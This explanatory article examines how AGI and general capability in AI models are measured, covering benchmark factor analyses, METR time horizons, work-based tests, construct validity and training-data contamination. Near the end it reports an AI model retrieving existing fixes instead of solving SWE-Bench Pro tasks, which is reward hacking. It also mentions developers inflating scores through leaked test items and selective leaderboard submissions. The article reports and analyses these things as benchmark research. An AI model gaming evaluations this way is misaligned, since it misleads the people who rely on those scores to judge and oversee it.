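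The winners are hard to assess as a group because public accounts of the results are limited. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece, reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It also reports that commenters on the forum Hacker News said another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. Even if they were right, that would not show that the benchmark was bad.

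*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, one of the winning entries in the executive functions track. It consists of simple strategy games in which the situation changes partway through. In one game, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. After the goal changed, Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote that committing to the farm had been a critical mistake, but then added, "I must finish what I started," and kept building. This is a clear failure of flexibility, and a test that recorded only wins and losses would not have shown the reason for it.

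The human comparison was much weaker than DeepMind's framework requires. The five people who tried the games found them easy, but they were far from a representative sample. The designer also points out that decades of research link people's test results to their success at work, while little comparable evidence exists for language models.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry, which asked models to schedule employees' shifts. A program computed the best possible schedule, and each model got a score from 0 to 100 for how close it came. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 100 on the small problems, 98.9 on the medium ones and 53.8 on the large ones, which had up to 3,360 slots to fill. The test shows where each model's planning starts to break down. But people might also do badly with 3,360 slots, so without human results nobody can turn 53.8 into a percentile.

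These are tests of single faculties. The DeepMind paper shows profiles only for three hypothetical systems, and no full profile of a real model seems to have appeared since. DeepMind's next Kaggle benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, has 544 prompts that test whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). That could help with one problem the framework raises, that a model's answers vary when it repeats a task, but it doesn't cover the ten faculties.

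### Do AI models have a *g*?

Testing each ability separately would be less necessary if AI models had a common factor like *g* in people. Researchers can look for one by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

Suppose researchers have results on five benchmarks. They first rescale the scores so that each benchmark has a variance (a measure of how much the models differ) of 1, which makes the total variance 5. They then use principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of the five scores that captures as much of that total as possible. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the best combination would capture only about 1 of the 5 units, or 20%. If every pair had the same correlation r, it would capture 1 + 4r units, so a correlation of 0.5 would give 3 units, or 60%. Factor analysis is similar but is meant to separate what the benchmarks share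 from what is specific to each one.

The studies found mostly positive correlations between tasks, but they differ on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two early studies. In 2023, Burnell and other researchers analyzed 29 language models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They identified three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73, a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialized knowledge.

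Later studies found a stronger general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component accounted for 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks.

The 90% figure depends on the choice of benchmarks. The five included HumanEval, a programming test, but not MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. Scores on those two tests had a correlation of only 0.04, so adding MMLU-Pro might have weakened the general factor. That correlation is uncertain, because some of the correlations in the paper come from as few as five models.

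The number of factors researchers find also depends on which models they test. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes much of the disagreement over that number to the changing population of AI systems. The systems tested in 2023 and 2026 were so different that their abilities may not have had the same structure.

### Why models might improve at everything together

Among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet tend to have bigger vocabularies because both increase with age. Nobody would infer a general ability from that correlation. Model size and release date could likewise make scores on different benchmarks correlate. A 2026 model usually uses more computation and better training data than a 2023 model, so it does better at coding, science and almost everything else.

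Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also finds in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that one dimension explains most of the differences between models. In a separate analysis, it found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. But it warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task.

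A fairer test would compare models released at about the same time and trained with similar amounts of computation. If the best of them at programming were also the best at biology and at reading charts, size and date could not explain it. But there are few such models, and companies rarely say how much computation they used. When Epoch AI removed the main dimension from its data, it called the largest remaining pattern "Claudiness," after Anthropic's Claude models. This suggests that companies' training choices also affect what their models are good at.

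Shared training could produce a common factor as well. Most language models learn from much of the same text, and their developers try to improve the same well-known skills. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) attributes any general factor in these models to overlapping training data, similar designs, sensitivity to prompts and the way models break up text. It concludes that the factor has nothing in common with human *g* and calls this a theorem, but listing possible causes doesn't prove that they are the actual ones.

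Even if scale explains the correlations, a real general ability could still exist. More computation might improve a shared capacity for reasoning that helps with every task, or it might improve hundreds of separate skills at once. The correlations would look the same in both cases. Researchers could better distinguish the two by training a model further on one skill, such as geometry, and testing whether it also improved at unrelated skills that the training didn't cover.

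Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If every model did, memory scores would not vary, so they could not correlate with other scores or affect the general factor. Models can therefore show a strong general factor even if they all share a serious gap. The factor shows that some models are better than others across many tests, not that any of them has the full range of human abilities.

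### One number from 41 benchmarks

The strong correlations do make it reasonable to combine benchmarks into an index for comparing models. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. A simple average wouldn't work, because few models have taken all the tests and the older tests are much easier. The index instead estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In simplified form:

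expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose model A scores 80% on an old test. Model B scores 95% on the old test and 40% on a new one. Model C has taken only the new test and scores 60%. A and C have no test in common, but both can be compared with B, which did better than A on the old test and worse than C on the new one. The index would rank C above B and B above A. Linking models this way lets the index cover many years, even though each benchmark eventually becomes saturated.

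The index is most useful for tracking the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on which the index is based, examines how to detect a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities, but covers only the simple case of an acceleration that begins at a single point. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used an index of this kind when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, combining public benchmarks with its own.

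But no point on the scale represents general intelligence. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which look like IQ scores but have no connection to how people perform. Epoch AI calls a value on the index an abstract number and publishes charts that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. Putting people on the same scale would be difficult because some tasks are easy for people and hard for models, while others are the reverse, so no single ranking of tasks by difficulty fits both.

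## Can performance at real work serve as the test?

Work has a human standard, unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, because employers and clients already decide whether it is good enough to pay for. Tests of work are also closer than puzzles to OpenAI's definition of AGI.

### A job and a cup of coffee

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, suggested an employment test to replace the Turing test. To pass, AI has to do the jobs people are ordinarily paid to do, and progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. That fraction could mislead if a thousand companies each built a machine for one occupation, because none would be general. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any job. Ng's Turing-AGI test, which includes a training period, is a small version of the same idea.

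The coffee test comes from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. A robot has to enter an ordinary home it has never seen, find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, and make a cup. The unfamiliar kitchen is the hard part, so making coffee in the developer's laboratory doesn't count. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, although they didn't always succeed on the first try. That is close to what Wozniak asked for, but a robot could excel in kitchens and be useless elsewhere. The test also excludes systems without hands, even one that could do all of a lawyer's work.

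Current models are much better at computer work than at whole jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, meaning almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He points out that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Nilsson's employment test counts whole jobs, so a system could meet Mollick's definition and still do badly on it.

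### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length is how long the task takes a skilled person. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean two hours of unsupervised work.

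METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as 4 hours long (the square root of 2 × 8). If METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

The AI system attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, to predict the success rate from the length of the task:

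success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The curve uses the logarithm of t, so going from 1 hour to 2 counts the same as going from 8 to 16.

Suppose the best fit for a model is h = 4 hours and β = 1. A 4-hour task gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. A 1-hour task gives 1 ÷ (1 + ¼), or 80%, and a 16-hour task gives 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. The model's 50% horizon is therefore 4 hours and its 80% horizon is 1 hour.

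The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded in every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
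| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the later 2025 figures are probably a little high.

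Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the new tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The old tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023, so part of that speed comes from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which made the line between them steeper.

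Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

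### METR runs out of tasks

METR thought 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person 8 hours or more. It had measured human times for only 5 of those and estimated the rest. None was longer than 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

When a model passes most of the long tasks, very little evidence remains to show where its success rate drops to half. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks when it added Mythos Preview to its chart in May. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had already made the same complaint in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) about the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, which she did not take literally. The confidence interval for that estimate contains Mythos Preview's entire interval.

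The choice of analysis also matters more at this end of the scale. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves to the results for Opus 4.6 lowered its 50% horizon by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks lowered it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

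In one check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures had made the fitted curve shallower, which stretched it further toward longer tasks.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that four out of five individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The times for the longest tasks are probably overestimates, because an unusually slow tester or a guess that was too high can put a task in that group. The choice of tasks is an even larger source of error, often a factor of two in either direction.

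These errors matter less for estimating the date of a development than for measuring a horizon exactly. If horizons double every four months or so, an error of a factor of two moves the date by only about four months. Choosing the wrong *kind* of task could move the date much further.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that measuring these abilities is also becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on some tasks, but models were weaker on work that required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. The models were also worse than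 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Measuring work outside a benchmark has its own problems. METR ran experiments in which software developers did some of their work with AI and some without. Early 2025 models slowed experienced developers down, and newer ones seem to speed them up. But some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the measured speedup probably misses much of the benefit.

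### Is half the time good enough?

Employees are expected to succeed at far more than half of their assignments, and AI time horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5's original horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve through those two points would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute.

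METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take a large number of very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are very similar. That is reasonable evidence about the pace of progress, but it doesn't show that a current model can handle work such as payroll unsupervised.

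How reliable a model must be for a job depends on the consequences of a failure. A programmer with good automatic tests can throw away a failed attempt and run the model again. If checking the work takes as long as doing it, a model that succeeds half the time may save no time.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that real work is harder than METR's tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. In October they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A rough logistic curve through the October figures for the two task lengths puts the 50% horizon at a little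 over two hours and the 80% horizon at about 15 minutes.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures with extrapolations of METR's trend. The extrapolation puts the best models at 26.7 hours with 80% success by September 2026, which is 133 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI's internal work. When he matches the models more closely, the ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. But the 26.7-hour figure was converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index and falls in a range METR could not test, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. A company's records can also make agents look worse than they are, for example if some of the tasks were impossible.

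Even so, error is unlikely to explain all of a gap that large. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with full instructions and a clear test of success. The human times also come from people new to the project. An engineer who knows the code may finish the same task much faster, so the task would count as shorter.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 took their tasks from a wider range of paid work and produced very different results. OpenAI built GDPval from 44 mostly computer-based occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

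The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under 48% of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month after GDPval, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects cover fields including video, architecture, product design and game development, and took the freelancers an average of about 29 hours each. Graders compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%.

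The models were of similar generations, so the gap came mostly from differences between the tests. A GDPval task is one well-described piece of work that takes an expert about seven hours on average. The tasks also tend to involve documents, which language models are good at. A freelance project may need a dozen files that work together. Suppose a project has eight parts and an agent has a 60% chance of doing each one acceptably. If the chances are independent, the agent will finish the whole project less than 2% of the time.

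The graders also answered different questions. An expert choosing between two reports may prefer the AI's even if neither is ready to send. A client who can't open the final video file will reject it, however good the script was. GDPval shows more about the quality of individual pieces of work, while the Remote Labor Index shows more about whether someone could delegate a whole project without supervising it. The 2.5% figure is also more than a year old, so it shouldn't be taken to describe the models of late 2026.

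Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it was a mistake to choose GDPval's subjects by share of GDP. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and omits government and real estate. This selection is sensible for tracking the most valuable uses of AI but wrong for testing OpenAI's definition, which covers most economically valuable work and so requires a sample of ordinary jobs as well.

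### When the tasks don't add up to a job

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could replace its own staff by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A follow-up in November tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*).

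An article that meets two-thirds of the criteria may save its editor a lot of time, but someone still has to notice which third is missing, and that takes much of the skill the AI was supposed to replace. Hong and colleagues also had the models gather context themselves and use the organization's tools, which most benchmarks don't require.

Reliability over time is another obstacle. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models worked simulated nine-hour days with changing responsibilities and company rules to follow. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed less than 20%. If each day were independent, even Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a work week only about one time in six.

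Failures are often not independent, though. A model that fails only one kind of task could do the rest of the job well. But if it fails that task every time, as GPT-5 did with a third of METR's two-hour tasks, trying again won't help. If the task is essential, as reconciling the accounts is to bookkeeping, the model can't do the job.

Jobs also involve deciding which tasks to do. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. An actual thousand-hour project is long because each step depends on the earlier ones, and the worker has to remember what failed and decide what to try next. A benchmark that supplies the list of tasks leaves part of this work untested.

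On the other hand, companies can rearrange jobs. If AI did 80% of the tasks in an office, the firm might give the remaining 20% to one person instead of five. AI would then have replaced four workers without passing Nilsson's test for any of their jobs. AI can therefore affect the economy well before it can do any of these jobs alone.

### Does this meet OpenAI's definition?

OpenAI's definition requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The evidence is strongest for outperforming people at particular tasks. GDPval's graders often preferred AI work to a professional's, but Epoch AI's results show that this doesn't extend to all office work.

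Current systems are weaker on autonomy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is impressive, but it falls short of "highly autonomous" because people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

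"Most" is the hardest condition in OpenAI's definition to check. The definition doesn't specify whether to count jobs, hours or wages, and none of the benchmarks covers physical work or in-person care. If those kinds of work accounted for 40% of all wages, a system that could do neither would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the remaining work, measured by wages, to pass half. The office tests don't show anything close to that, so the case that current models meet the definition is weak.

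Cotra reached the same verdict about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. The writer Dean Ball had suggested that it met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026, because people could still do useful cognitive work that the model couldn't, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She thought models were still behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which would explain why they did worse on long, open-ended projects than on single tasks.

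Cotra did not find the argument over the word very interesting and proposed a more concrete milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. If every human suddenly died, the AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. To do so, they would need to keep the power stations running, mine quartz, manufacture chips and build the robots that do all this. She thought such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

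The milestone is less vague than "most economically valuable work," because someone could go through the supply chain and check where people are still needed. Cotra admits there may be a confusing period when humans do only odd jobs. The milestone is also a very late signal, since a system could meet every definition of general intelligence in use while people still ran the mines and chip factories.

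Nothing like a self-sufficient population exists yet, but the software part of the chain has moved quickly. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation in which METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued, although its published report omits its reasons for thinking so. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' own work about tenfold to double the overall pace, because they also depend on computing power for experiments. She calls that estimate very uncertain.

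METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

Cotra's more modest forecast fared worse. In January she guessed that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she was calling her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

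## Why can a high score be a false sign of general ability?

An accurate test score can still lead people to a false conclusion about what else a system can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, but more than three years later, Epoch AI found that far better models did not meet the standard it sets for its employees.

### What a bar exam shows about a person

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, and puts it at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. That percentile was too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) explains that Eric Martínez showed it came from a comparison with February test-takers in Illinois. Many of them had already failed in July, and the February group scores well below test-takers in general.

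GPT-4 would have passed the bar exam regardless of which test-takers it was compared with. But Riemer and Peter (2026) argue in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* that a pass shows less about a model than about a person. The understanding a student needs to pass carries over to a lawyer's job, but a model that passes has shown only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions.

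Suppose 1,000 people take the exam and 600 of them could do competent legal work. The exam is passed by 540 of those 600 and by 40 of the other 400. Someone who passes has a 93% chance of being competent (540 out of 580), up from 60% before the exam.

Now suppose 1,000 AI systems take the same exam, and 600 of them are competent too. Again 540 of those pass. But the other 400 systems have absorbed far more legal text than any student could read, and 280 of them pass as well. A system that passes has only a 66% chance of being competent (540 out of 820), so the exam has revealed very little. In general:

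odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate with the ability ÷ pass rate without it)

The last number in this formula is the hard one to find for language models, because researchers would have to compare the exam scores of many models with the quality of their legal work. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that GPT-4 had passed the exam only once, and that OpenAI had revealed too little about the model's training for outsiders to judge what the pass meant. It still calls the performance impressive, because parts of the exam require drafting memos about complicated cases.

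Exam writers also leave out abilities they can assume people have. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can do arithmetic with larger numbers. Human exams rarely repeat a question in different words, although rewording a question can change a language model's answer.

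Chess is the best-known historical case. People need foresight, memory and judgment to play it well, and many thought a machine would need general intelligence to match them. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, note that chess was one of the first games to fascinate AI researchers and became a stand-in for national technological achievement during the Cold War. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through millions of positions a second, but it could do nothing else. Language models are far less narrow. GPT-4 took the bar exam and many others without anyone rebuilding it for each one, but language models too may reach answers by methods no person could use.

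### Does the test measure what its name says?

Bean and a team led from the Oxford Internet Institute reviewed how benchmark makers deal with construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers published at six major AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. From these, 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how its tasks were chosen and how the paper supported its claims.

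| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. The lack of statistics matters too, because on a 200-question test, the difference between scores of 80% and 83% can easily be due to luck.

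The experts in the review assessed how researchers designed and reported their benchmarks. They didn't test whether the scores predict anything, so a benchmark with a poor definition could still be useful. Their judgments were also only moderately consistent. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. The rankings should be similar for two tests of the same ability and less similar for tests of different abilities.

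Companies often use BBQ, one of the benchmarks, to report how biased their models are. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. When a company reports progress on bias using this score, its model may instead have improved at reading comprehension.

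Raji and colleagues object more fundamentally that no finite set of data can represent a general ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms have arbitrary themes, including one just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Their main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers treated these as measures of general vision and language ability, although their makers had chosen the tasks largely for convenience. Raji and colleagues set AGI aside, but their argument applies even more strongly to it, because general intelligence covers more than vision or language.

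A finite test can still be valid. A poll of 1,000 people can represent millions of voters if the pollster picks them at random from a list of voters. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that general intelligence covers, so a benchmark maker can't sample them at random. Where a list exists, as with occupations, a finite test can support a claim about everything on it. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful and object mainly to the claims of generality.

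An imperfect test may still predict how a model will do elsewhere, and data from Desai and colleagues support this. Models that ranked high on knowledge tests also tended to rank high on reasoning tests, and correlations between the two kinds of test were often as strong as those within each kind. In a separate analysis, the researchers tried to predict which questions a model would get right. Giving each model a separate ability score for each capability test, rather than one score for all of them, improved the predictions by only about 0.012 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

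These results count against Riemer and Peter's claim that a human exam measures only a model's performance on that exam. But they show only that benchmarks predict other benchmarks of a similar kind, not that benchmarks predict performance at work. The researchers compared rankings, and one model can rank above another on every test even if neither can run a payroll department. They also left out tasks that take more than one exchange or need a human grader, which excludes most long projects.

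### Answers in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways a developer can raise a score without a matching gain in ability. "Benchmaxxing" is training a model on material that resembles the test, as developers can do with ARC puzzles. "Benchleaking" is contamination of the training data with the actual test items.

Researchers gave two models 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, along with modified versions from another benchmark, MaxxBench. Some changes were as small as requiring lowercase filenames. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the modified ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

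Familiarity with the originals could explain these drops, but the modified tasks may also be harder. Testing both versions on programmers who had seen neither could have shown how much harder. Both models still solved most of the modified tasks, so they clearly had real programming ability, but their original scores probably exaggerated it.

There is more direct evidence of leaked test items. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, answered one problem from the HumanEval programming test, then produced the next four problems in order, with their official solutions and the original's misspelling of "example". None of this was in its input. The researchers ran a similar check on four models and 20 benchmarks, then recalculated each model's average score, counting every leaked item as wrong.

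| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average without credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE went from first place to last. The adjustment is deliberately harsh, because it gives a model no credit for a leaked problem, even one the model could have solved unaided. Unless the check missed many leaks, ERNIE's real average is between the two figures. The small losses for Hy3 and DeepSeek show that a model can do well without memorizing much of the test.

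In extreme cases, a model can get a high score almost entirely by memorization. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that was deliberately overfitted to public tests. It scored 99.5% on NarrativeQA, a test of understanding stories, while the best ordinary model in the comparison, GPT-4o, scored 80.4%.

Leaks can also ruin a benchmark that the whole industry relies on. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model gets a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce official fixes or exact details of the task descriptions for some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved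 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting to have a specific name, which the description didn't mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the name and roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken. In 9.4% of all the tasks, the fault that human reviewers found most often was a test too weak to catch an incomplete fix. A model can also look up an answer during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix, instead of working one out, in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro.

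Keeping the test items secret helps, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test set deals with only one of them. Writing new items doesn't fully solve the problem either. Researchers often test for contamination by checking whether a model does worse on questions about material published after its training ended. According to *Test of Time* (2025), there was no such drop when a language model wrote the questions from papers known to be in the training data. A steady score on new questions is therefore weak evidence that the old ones were uncontaminated.

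### Picking the best of 27

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, which work roughly like chess ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means that a model should win about 64% of its contests, leaving out ties.

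*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

A company can raise its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose it submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way. Some copies will score too high by chance and others too low. On average, the best of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high.

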